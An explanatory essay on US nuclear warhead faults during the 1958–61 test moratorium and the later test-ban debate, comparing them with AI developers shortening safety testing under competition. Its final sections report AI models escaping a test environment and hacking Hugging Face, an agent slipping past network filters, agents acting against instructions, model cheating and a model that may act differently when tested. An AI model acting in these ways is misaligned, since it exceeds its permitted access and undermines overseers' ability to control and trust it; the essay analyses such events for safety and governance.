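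### What is still secret

These counts are probably too low. Miller and colleagues set out to describe problems that involved nuclear tests after deployment, and they state that most stockpile problems were fixed without such tests. Their list therefore omits most faults, including known ones in the W56 and W58, and cannot show what share of all faults nuclear testing revealed.

They also leave out how many warheads each fault affected. They say only that problems of this kind affected "many thousands" of deployed weapons between 1958 and 1987. Without figures for each weapon, we can't work out how much of the American arsenal was unreliable in, say, 1962, when the W52 was useless, the ageing problem was still poorly understood and the W47's safing devices had begun to age.

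Miller and colleagues list one unnamed weapon as the WXX. They say only that Livermore designed it, that a new concern had recently arisen about its one-point safety under certain conditions, and that a nuclear test removed the concern. Its inclusion may explain why they list 15 designs when *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, written in the same year, reviews 14.

The fullest insider account of the moratorium is the history by Ogle, who collected original documents and interviewed more than 70 participants. The government classified the manuscript, and censors removed passages and whole pages from the public version.

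## Was the cause the deadline, the test ban or the limits of knowledge?

Supporters of nuclear testing blamed the warhead faults of 1958–1961 on the test moratorium, while their critics blamed the decision to field warheads without proper testing. Designers may also have known too little to avoid such faults under any policy. It probably took both the moratorium and a fixed delivery date to cause the W47's troubles, but several other warheads would probably have had faults even if testing had continued.

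### The case for testing

The argument about causes was partly an argument about whether to keep testing. In 1983 Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said the American deterrent could not stay credible for long without nuclear testing. Physics Today (1983) quoted him in an article by a weapons-laboratory employee who thought a comprehensive test ban was feasible and vital. In 1987 Congress was considering a bill to end funding for tests above one kiloton, when the limit was 150 kilotons. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued for continued testing and cited Rosengren's study of past faults.

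Rosengren argued that because the stockpile had developed serious faults before, a ban on testing could be expected to undercut the country's ability to keep it reliable. In a fuller version of the argument, Miller and colleagues said that warheads change as they age, and that calculations and non-nuclear experiments cannot always show whether a change matters. They said that deciding then requires good judgment, which comes from experience of nuclear tests. About a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment.

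They conceded that experienced staff could keep the stockpile reliable without tests, but thought this might last only three to five years. They cited the moratorium, when the laboratories began to lose skilled people within three years.

The moratorium is weak evidence for this point about judgment. Los Alamos chose the W52's new explosive soon after its last tests, when its designers had plenty of recent experience. That experience made them confident, but they had not tested this particular warhead, and they were wrong. Their mistake is a reason to test every new or changed design before fielding it. That conclusion is narrower than Rosengren's, and his main critic could accept it.

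### Kidder's reply

That critic was Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist whose views Congress had asked for in 1987. He wrote the *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* and, after Rosengren defended his study, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. Kidder concluded that none of Rosengren's examples showed that the United States needed nuclear explosions to stay confident in an existing stockpile of thoroughly tested weapons. Some of the faults could be found and corrected without a nuclear test, and the others were in warheads, including the W47, that had entered the stockpile without adequate testing.

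*Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* concluded that the 1987 stockpile was robust enough for the country to trust rebuilt warheads without exploding any of them, provided the government made sure it could still get the materials. It also recommended that the government fund a "Readiness Program" to prepare for a test ban.

Miller and colleagues answered that designers usually explode a weapon design fewer than ten times in its life, too few to test it thoroughly. They also doubted that anyone could rebuild a warhead exactly. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, suppliers of some materials had gone out of business. The ingredients of one organic material changed significantly after two years in storage, even when refrigerated, so buying a large supply in advance would not have helped.

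Much of the dispute depends on what "adequately tested" means, and Kidder's use of the term can become circular. If any fault that a test could have revealed proves the testing inadequate, an adequately tested warhead can never have such a fault. A fairer standard would be whether the designers had detonated the final design, with all its important parts, before it entered service. The W52 fails this standard because nobody had detonated one with the new explosive. The W47 probably fails it too, because of the safing device.

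The W84 is a harder case for Kidder. Livermore designed this warhead for the ground-launched cruise missile and tested the final development version, including at high and low temperatures. It then made several small changes for production, all of which its engineers judged harmless. After one warhead had been in the field for a year, the laboratory modified it slightly to simulate ageing and exploded it. The yield was lower than expected, and the known changes could not account for the shortfall. Kidder could reasonably reply that Livermore should have exploded a production model first, but he would be conceding that small changes can matter in ways that experts do not foresee, and rebuilding a warhead always involves small changes.

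It would help to know how often serious faults appeared when testing was allowed. Five of the ten designs added to the stockpile between 1961 and 1964 needed later nuclear tests, as did three of the eleven designs in the 1987 arsenal that had been added since 1970. With numbers this small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four if both groups were equally prone to faults.

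The severity of the faults is more informative. Among the three later designs, the W80 failed in the cold, but Los Alamos caught this just before deployment. The W79 artillery shell's reduced capability was well known, and further testing resolved concern about the W84's low yield. By 1987 Miller and colleagues had reported nothing in this group as bad as the W52's collapse in yield or the W47's duds. Tests before deployment seem to have caught the worst reliability faults and missed some smaller ones. Better computers and the lessons of the 1960s must also have helped.

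Neither side of the dispute defended fielding a new design without a nuclear test. Even some advocates of a much tighter test ban wanted to keep some testing. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed unlimited testing below one kiloton at a special site, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile's reliability.

In 1960, though, the United States was fielding new warhead designs under a complete test ban. The government could have allowed more tests or fielded fewer warheads, but the debate in the 1980s was almost entirely about testing.

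### Could the Navy have waited?

The moratorium did not oblige anyone to deploy Polaris in 1960. Eisenhower could have ordered a delay when he approved the yearly stockpile memorandum, or the Secretary of Defense could have asked for one. The Atomic Energy Commission could have told them that the warhead was not ready, and Livermore could have refused to vouch for it.

A refusal by the laboratory might not have held for long. Miller and colleagues worried that if responsible scientists refused to certify a rebuilt warhead, pressure could lead others to certify it. They compared this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which they blamed on a common human tendency to put expediency ahead of judgment. They were arguing against a test ban, but a laboratory faces the same pressure whenever it has to deliver by a fixed date.

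No published account seems to describe anyone proposing to delay the W47, so the apparent drawbacks of a delay have to be inferred. The country would have relied for longer on bombers and missiles at known locations, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Navy would have given the Air Force more time to win the argument over which service should provide the deterrent. Livermore would have had to admit that it could not yet keep the promise that had won it the job. Only the first of these would have harmed national security, but the other two would have fallen on the people who had to ask for the delay.

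The length of the delay can be estimated only with hindsight. An optimistic estimate comes from the W52, for which Los Alamos successfully tested a new design within three months of the failure. At that pace, Livermore might have had a safe primary around the end of 1961 and warheads at sea some time in 1962. The B43, which needed a long series of tests, suggests a longer wait, as does the W58, which entered service in 1964 and reportedly had the same primary that later replaced the W47's. The first patrol would have slipped by somewhere between a year and a half and four years.

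Eisenhower did not have even that rough estimate in 1960. It is hard to blame him for fielding the country's least vulnerable missiles rather than delaying them indefinitely over a safety problem that Livermore said it had solved.

A partial delay would have been easier to defend. The Navy could have sent the first few submarines to sea with the W47 and held back most of the warhead order until Livermore could test a primary that needed no safing device. This would have put some missiles out of reach of a surprise attack while limiting the number of warheads that depended on an untried mechanism. Instead the government sped up the submarine programme in the spring of 1960.

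The production dates also suggest that the test ban was not the only cause. Factories reportedly made W47s until 1964, so for well over half of the production period no moratorium prevented Livermore from developing a different primary. After the moratorium, the main obstacle was that nobody knew about the corrosion. The safing device still appeared to work, and the laboratory had many other designs to test, so it had no urgent reason to reconsider the primary.

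### What the designers could not know

In the late 1950s designers could not calculate whether a primary was one-point safe, and they did not fully understand the tests they used instead. This lack of knowledge affected even the B28, which Los Alamos developed while testing was allowed. The laboratory based the design on tests completed in 1956, but in 1958 it still did not know that the weapon's safety was in doubt. The moratorium helped in this case, because designers had no new tests to prepare and so had time to re-examine the old results.

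A few more tests in 1959 also would not have revealed that the new boosted designs lost yield as they aged, because the warheads were still too new.

The table below gives a rough judgment of what more testing or a later deadline would have changed. It assumes a two-year delay, with testing resuming when it actually did.

| Fault | Would continued testing have prevented it? | Would a two-year delay have prevented it? |
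|---|---|---|
| W47's unsafe primary | Probably | Possibly, if the redesign went quickly |
| W47's corroded safing device | Probably, by making the device unnecessary | Possibly, for the same reason |
| W52's low yield | Almost certainly | Yes, if Los Alamos used the time to test it |
| B28's doubtful safety | No, it arose while testing was allowed | Probably, because the doubt emerged in 1959 |
| Loss of yield with age in seven designs | Only if someone exploded an aged warhead | Probably not |

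The moratorium explains the W47 fairly well and the W52 in part, but not the B28 or the ageing problem.

Designers can get by with less knowledge if they leave a generous margin for error. Miller and colleagues explain that Livermore's first test of a new device usually went well because its designers deliberately built in "fat". Surprises came later, when they trimmed the device to fit a particular weapon, added safety features or tested it in extreme conditions. The laboratories could have made more durable warheads that depended less on testing, but these would have been larger and heavier and would have required changes to the missiles.

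Livermore could not solve the safety problem of its Polaris warhead by making the primary bigger, because a larger warhead would have needed a larger missile or shortened the range of the planned one. Livermore therefore needed precise knowledge just as it was losing nuclear testing, its main way of getting it. Both the promise of a very small warhead and the deadline contributed to the problem.

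### A safety fault from the testing years

If ignorance was an important cause, similar safety faults should also have appeared in warheads that designers developed while testing was allowed. A well-known case of such a fault became public in 1990.

In February of that year the directors of the weapons laboratories told a congressional panel that they were concerned about the arsenal's safety, and in May the Washington Post ran six articles on the subject. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder's reply to a congressman that August, identified three artillery shells that did not fully meet nuclear safety requirements. One was the W79, an 8-inch shell designed by Livermore that entered the stockpile in 1980.

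Congress also asked for an independent review by a panel under Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, whose findings appeared in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Supercomputers had become more than a hundred times more powerful, and in the previous three years designers had begun to calculate the course of an accidental detonation in three dimensions. Their older two-dimensional calculations assumed a symmetry that a real accident might not have. The panel concluded that the old models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than people had believed.

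The panel discussed individual warheads in a classified section, so it did not publicly connect the new calculations to the W79 by name. The connection is very likely, however, because the panel praised the government for quickly modifying the artillery shells to remove "a serious safety concern", and Kidder had named the W79 as one of those shells.

The United States tested nuclear weapons throughout the W79's development, but the shell still entered service with a safety fault that remained for years. Miller and colleagues discussed the W79 in 1987 and mentioned only the part that Livermore had been unable to manufacture in time. That part shows that the W79 also had a demanding schedule, but nothing published links the schedule to the safety fault. The explanation that applied to the B28 is more likely: the laboratory could test only the accidents it thought of, and its calculations were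 not good enough to reveal the others.

The W79 shows that an unsafe primary could reach the field without a test ban, and perhaps without unusual haste. Its designers were able to test but did not know that there was anything to fix. This weakens any account that blames the moratorium for every safety fault of 1958–1961. The moratorium could still be to blame in the W47's case, because Livermore already knew about that fault and needed tests to design it out.

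Brent Scowcroft, the President's National Security Adviser, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy in July 1990 that the revelations showed the importance of testing, both for finding weaknesses and for correcting them. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, reproduced this argument. He estimated that 10 to 20 tests would be enough to develop safer replacements for the Minuteman and Trident warheads, if anyone decided they were needed, and that the artillery shells could be made safe without any tests.

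Scowcroft's argument about finding weaknesses fits the evidence poorly. According to the panel, better calculations revealed the greater risk, even though testing had been available for many years. His argument about how far anyone could trust the calculations was stronger. Designers check their models against past explosions, so the computer models of 1990 were credible partly because of tests in earlier decades.

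### Faults that officials already knew about

Other findings by Drell's panel had little to do with missing knowledge. Since 1974, people had repeatedly raised concerns about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that American bombers carried while on alert. A fire or a crash near a runway might have scattered its plutonium or caused a nuclear detonation. The Air Force kept the missile on these bombers until June 1990, when the Defense Secretary removed it after the concerns became public. An earlier review had found it "distressing" that the government identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

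The House Armed Services Committee's panel attributed the slow progress to the weapons programme's priorities. For decades the programme had put military performance and the production of new weapons first, and officials had assumed that existing designs were safe enough. There was no test ban or deadline at the time that could explain the slow progress.

The same priorities shaped the W88, the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the government decided not to use insensitive high explosive in it. This explosive is much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire, but has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. Using it would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or somewhat reducing each warhead's yield. Officials judged the safety benefit too small to justify any of these, because submarine missiles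 are kept far from aircraft that could catch fire. The choice was defensible, and Kidder thought the W88 met the safety requirements as it was. But Drell's panel wanted the decision reopened, partly because people by then better understood how uncertain the old risk estimates were.

These later cases suggest that the attitude behind the October 1960 deadline would have persisted without it. People in the weapons programme tended to treat performance and delivery as requirements, and safety doubts as something to deal with along the way. The deadline made this worse by leaving no time to resolve those doubts. The B28 is an important exception, since the military was willing to ground it.

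The panel and Kidder also questioned the 1968 standard, which requires a primary to be one-point safe without a mechanical safing device and so makes the W47's device look worse than it was. Kidder pointed out that a primary that meets the standard can still produce a large nuclear yield if an accident sets off its explosive at several points almost at once. Mechanical safing protects against that too, so a warhead with a good safing device could be safer overall than one whose primary is inherently one-point safe. By 1990 the United States had used such devices successfully for more than twenty years. Livermore's idea in 1959 was sound, even though the W47's device failed.

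### The argument after testing ended

The W79 did not stay in the arsenal for long. President George H. W. Bush ordered large cuts in nuclear weapons in September 1991, and Kidder's *A Post-Bush Initiative Update* (1991) listed the shell among the weapons to be eliminated. By the mid-1990s, retirements had mostly resolved the concerns of Drell's panel, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Retiring a weapon requires no nuclear test or new calculation, but Kidder's dispute with his colleagues had been about weapons the country meant to keep.

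By 1997 the United States was observing a test ban, and the Senate was examining a treaty to make it permanent. *Senate Hearing 105-267* includes the 1987 report by Miller, Brown and Alonso, so senators had access to the histories of the W47 and W52 more than three decades after the events. Kidder returned to the subject in *Nature*, also in 1997. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he found serious flaws in the government's plans for maintaining its expertise under a ban and preferred to rebuild proven weapons when necessary.

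He proposes that a country that cannot test its warheads should change them as little as possible. This addresses failures like the W52's, which followed an untested change. The objection from 1987 still applies, because suppliers close and materials vary, so someone has to decide whether each small difference matters.

The laboratories now make such decisions largely with computer models. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes how designers adjust uncertain parameters in their models, which they call tuning or calibration. It also refers to a certification method called the quantification of margins and uncertainties. Designers estimate how far a warhead exceeds the minimum performance it needs, and compare this margin with the uncertainty in their estimate. Suppose a primary had to release 10 units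 of energy to set off the second stage, and the models predicted 14 units, give or take 2. The margin would be 4 units, twice the uncertainty. If the uncertainty were 5 units, it would exceed the margin, and designers could be much less confident that the primary would set off the second stage.

The W52's designers were very confident in their prediction, but evidently they badly underestimated its uncertainty. Under the modern method, designers must state that uncertainty explicitly so that others can challenge it, but the method still depends on their knowing what to include. A model tuned to past explosions is most trustworthy for warheads similar to the ones exploded, and less so for a new design or one with a different explosive.

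The moratorium is therefore a good precedent for arguing that the United States should not field a substantially new warhead without a nuclear test. It is a much weaker precedent for resuming tests to maintain old warheads that the laboratories have already tested. The best evidence for resuming those tests is the ageing problem of the 1960s, which Livermore and Los Alamos discovered only when they exploded old warheads. But even Miller and colleagues thought in 1987 that such a problem was much less likely to happen again.

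## Do AI developers release systems before safety testing is finished?

Unlike warhead designers in 1960, AI developers are free to test their systems, but competition affects when they release them. Newspapers reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had shortened safety testing to days to meet launch dates. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models over safety concerns. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing, but weaker evidence that it released a model before testing was finished.

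### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first and deploys its system. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

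A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if the winning system causes a disaster, whoever built it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how skilled anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong, and each can expect a payoff of 0.5. Now suppose one team cuts its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 0.595, and its expected payoff rises too:

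0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54

The other team has the same reason to cut safety. Both stop cutting at 0.5, a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own safety alone. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and cutting further to 0.4 would lower it to 0.595 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24. The race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

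For n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the equilibrium level of safety is

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because cutting corners gains little when skill mostly decides the race. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
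|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up. If everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close contests. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ. It would get s − Δ by doing so, or s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. The two are equal when

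s = Δ / e

which is the safest the leader can afford to be. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

Adding teams makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot.

### Which assumptions fit the warheads?

Some parts of the model fit the warhead programmes well. The Navy and Livermore both stood to gain by delivering early, and time spent on safety delayed delivery. Enmity was close to 1 between the United States and the Soviet Union, but much lower between the Navy and the Air Force, since each service would rather have the other deter the Soviet Union than have nobody do it.

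But the winner did not take everything, since the Air Force kept its missiles after Polaris went to sea and Los Alamos went on designing warheads. Also, the teams in the model give up safety, whereas Livermore gave up reliability by adding a safing device that later jammed.

The pressure on Livermore came from a date the Navy had promised, not from a team close behind it. In the model, a team that is far ahead can be careful, but a large lead would not have given Livermore more time to meet the Navy's date.

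Teams in the model also choose their exact level of risk, so a team that sets s at 0.9 knows it is accepting a 10% chance of disaster. Los Alamos did not know the corresponding risk for the W52 or the B28, and such ignorance contributed to several of the warhead faults.

The model's assumption about information fits the warhead case worst. Its teams don't know their rival's skill but do know the range it comes from, so they have no reason to exaggerate that skill. In 1957, by contrast, American officials hurried because they did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

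More recent theory comes closer to that experience. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This does not really contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams choose once and never see what the others do. Firms that interact repeatedly can respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down too, but only if they can see that restraint.

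Races of this kind can also have more than one stable outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to the maximum. If the hazard is low, they may race for ever. At intermediate hazard levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the same firms with the same technology could settle into either. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

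*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attaches numbers to a similar choice. If both teams always play safe, each expects 59 points. A team that always cuts corners against a safe rival expects 121.6, provided it avoids disaster. Cutting corners therefore pays unless the chance of disaster is at least

1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515

Above about 92%, playing safe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between the two figures, each team does best by copying the other. The exact thresholds depend on the points the experimenters chose, and in this game a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. Even so, a 50% chance of losing everything was not enough to make playing safe worthwhile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that government officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of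 an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Testing to meet a launch date

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol for GPT-4 Omni, a new model for ChatGPT, to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol was meant to prevent catastrophic harm. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

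The Post relied on three anonymous sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one as saying "We basically failed at the process". The team had one week for the tests, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the company's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, also called the timing squeezed, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

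OpenAI's spokesman said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners, Windows Central reported. Both accounts could be true, since the team may have run every test on its list without having time to follow up an odd result. The party is more worrying because it suggests that the company's leaders did not expect the tests to affect the launch date.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One current tester called this reckless. The newspaper cited eight sources and linked the change to competition with Google, Meta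 and xAI, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. The framework describes what OpenAI intended to do and does not show how long testers had to test any particular model.

Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because software can now do some of the work that people did by hand in 2023, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less study. The sources' claims that testing had become less thorough, with fewer people and less money behind it, are harder to explain away. Some researchers also said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for whether its models could help with biological weapons. Many outlets repeated these stories, but there were only two investigations, both based on anonymous sources. The investigations provide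 good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing under competitive pressure, but they don't show that it released a dangerous model as a result.

### Who can delay a release?

A safety test can affect a launch only if a bad result can stop the launch. In 2024 the US government relied mainly on AI companies' voluntary promises, but some legal requirements have followed. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how it complies with a California transparency law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) states there that its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

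OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities by level. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of managers, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

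These rules are stricter in one respect than any Livermore worked under, because they can halt work on a system long before delivery. But the executives who decide whether the safeguards are adequate also decide when to launch. If a rival is about to release something better, those executives have a reason to interpret "sufficiently minimised" loosely. The Navy had a similar incentive in 1960, when it badly wanted the warheads it was about to accept.

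In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some AI safety experts thought the models might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, July 2026).

### The pauses of August and September 2026

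On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company said it would slow Astra's development and expand testing until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and so did much of the other work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. The company had also begun monitoring far more of its training, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

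Forlini (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI continued to work on products for customers. Anthropic, one of its main competitors, responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training, after its agents took real-world actions against instructions.

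The second OpenAI pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web in a training exercise found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause on 25 September.

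The pause ended on 1 October, after engineers added two independent layers of network blocking. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. That seems much slower than the procedure announced in August, which gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

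These pauses are evidence that AI developers will sometimes delay despite competition. OpenAI paused even though its rivals could use the time. The Astra decision came partly from an internal evaluation, so a test result helped change a schedule, which doesn't seem to have happened with the W47.

The pauses were also short. One lasted two weeks and a later one lasted eleven days, though some work stayed on hold for longer. A delay to Polaris would have had to last until after the moratorium, but an AI company can start testing a repair the same day. It therefore has less excuse for releasing a system with a known fault.

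The companies also acted mainly after something had gone wrong. Fortune reported that Roon, an anonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time the labs would slow down before a loss of control.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, tries to make such decisions routine. It divides a model's life into research, internal use, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short of the company's standard. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published two days earlier, announced that four outside organisations would begin independent assessments of OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

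The new reviews are more demanding than a test rushed through in launch week, but OpenAI wrote the rules and still decides whether to release a model. Those rules will be harder to follow when a review raises serious doubts about a model in the same week that a competitor launches a better one.

OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits. It argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the exact limits or how a company would pass the first check.

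In the racing model, such an agreement would let the teams leave an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Most of the serious competitors would have to join and be able to check on one another. Governments could help, but in September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. His reasoning differs from the model, in which a large, visible lead allows more caution. He had agreed the same week to share information with President Xi about AI dangers.

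### Tests that may not settle the question

AI developers can run almost any test, but they often don't know which result would show that a model is safe. Livermore had a different problem in 1959, when it knew which test it needed but was not allowed to run it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of the model's written reasoning, which helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions to reduce the risk that the measurements were misleading. METR called the evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

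Unlike a warhead, an AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it. According to Fortune, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation while it was taking real actions. If a model acts on such beliefs, its behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use may be poor guides to each other.

A company could run many AI models the millions of times needed to demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate, which was not feasible with warheads, but the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested. Los Alamos learned this in 1959, when it realised that a device could pass when detonated at one point and fail when detonated at another. A language model has far more possible inputs than a warhead's primary has detonation points, and some users will look for inputs that make the model fail.

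OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, acknowledges the problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants to require such documentation before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

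This makes it difficult to say when the testing of an AI model is finished. A company can complete its list of tests, but it has no accepted equivalent of the four-pound limit, which at least defined failure for warhead designers. Without such a standard, a company can easily end testing because the launch date has arrived.

### Changing a model after release

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once or switch it off. The Navy lacked this advantage when the W47's safing devices began to stick, and Livermore had to replace the primary in warheads already in service.

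OpenAI did something similar with a model that had pursued misaligned actions during long tasks. It changed the model's training, added monitoring that could pause a session, and replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. IT Brief New Zealand reported in August 2026 that the new controls caught far more of the bad actions. OpenAI argued that failures in real use had helped it build better tests. Los Alamos and Livermore also learned from weapons in service, but it took them years.

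An early release is easier to defend when faults are easy to fix, and a fault that would take years to remove from a stockpile might take days to remove from a chatbot. But being able to fix faults quickly also tempts a company to let its users do the testing. That is tolerable for faults that annoy people, but not for a fault that could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

Withdrawing a system can't prevent harm that happens before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and the main model involved was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to publish, according to 日本時事新聞. Checks tied to a launch date would have come too late. This is a good reason for the November rules to also cover training and staff use.

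A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version or remove its safeguards, even if the developer publishes a better one. The military, by contrast, could order its faulty warheads back for repair.
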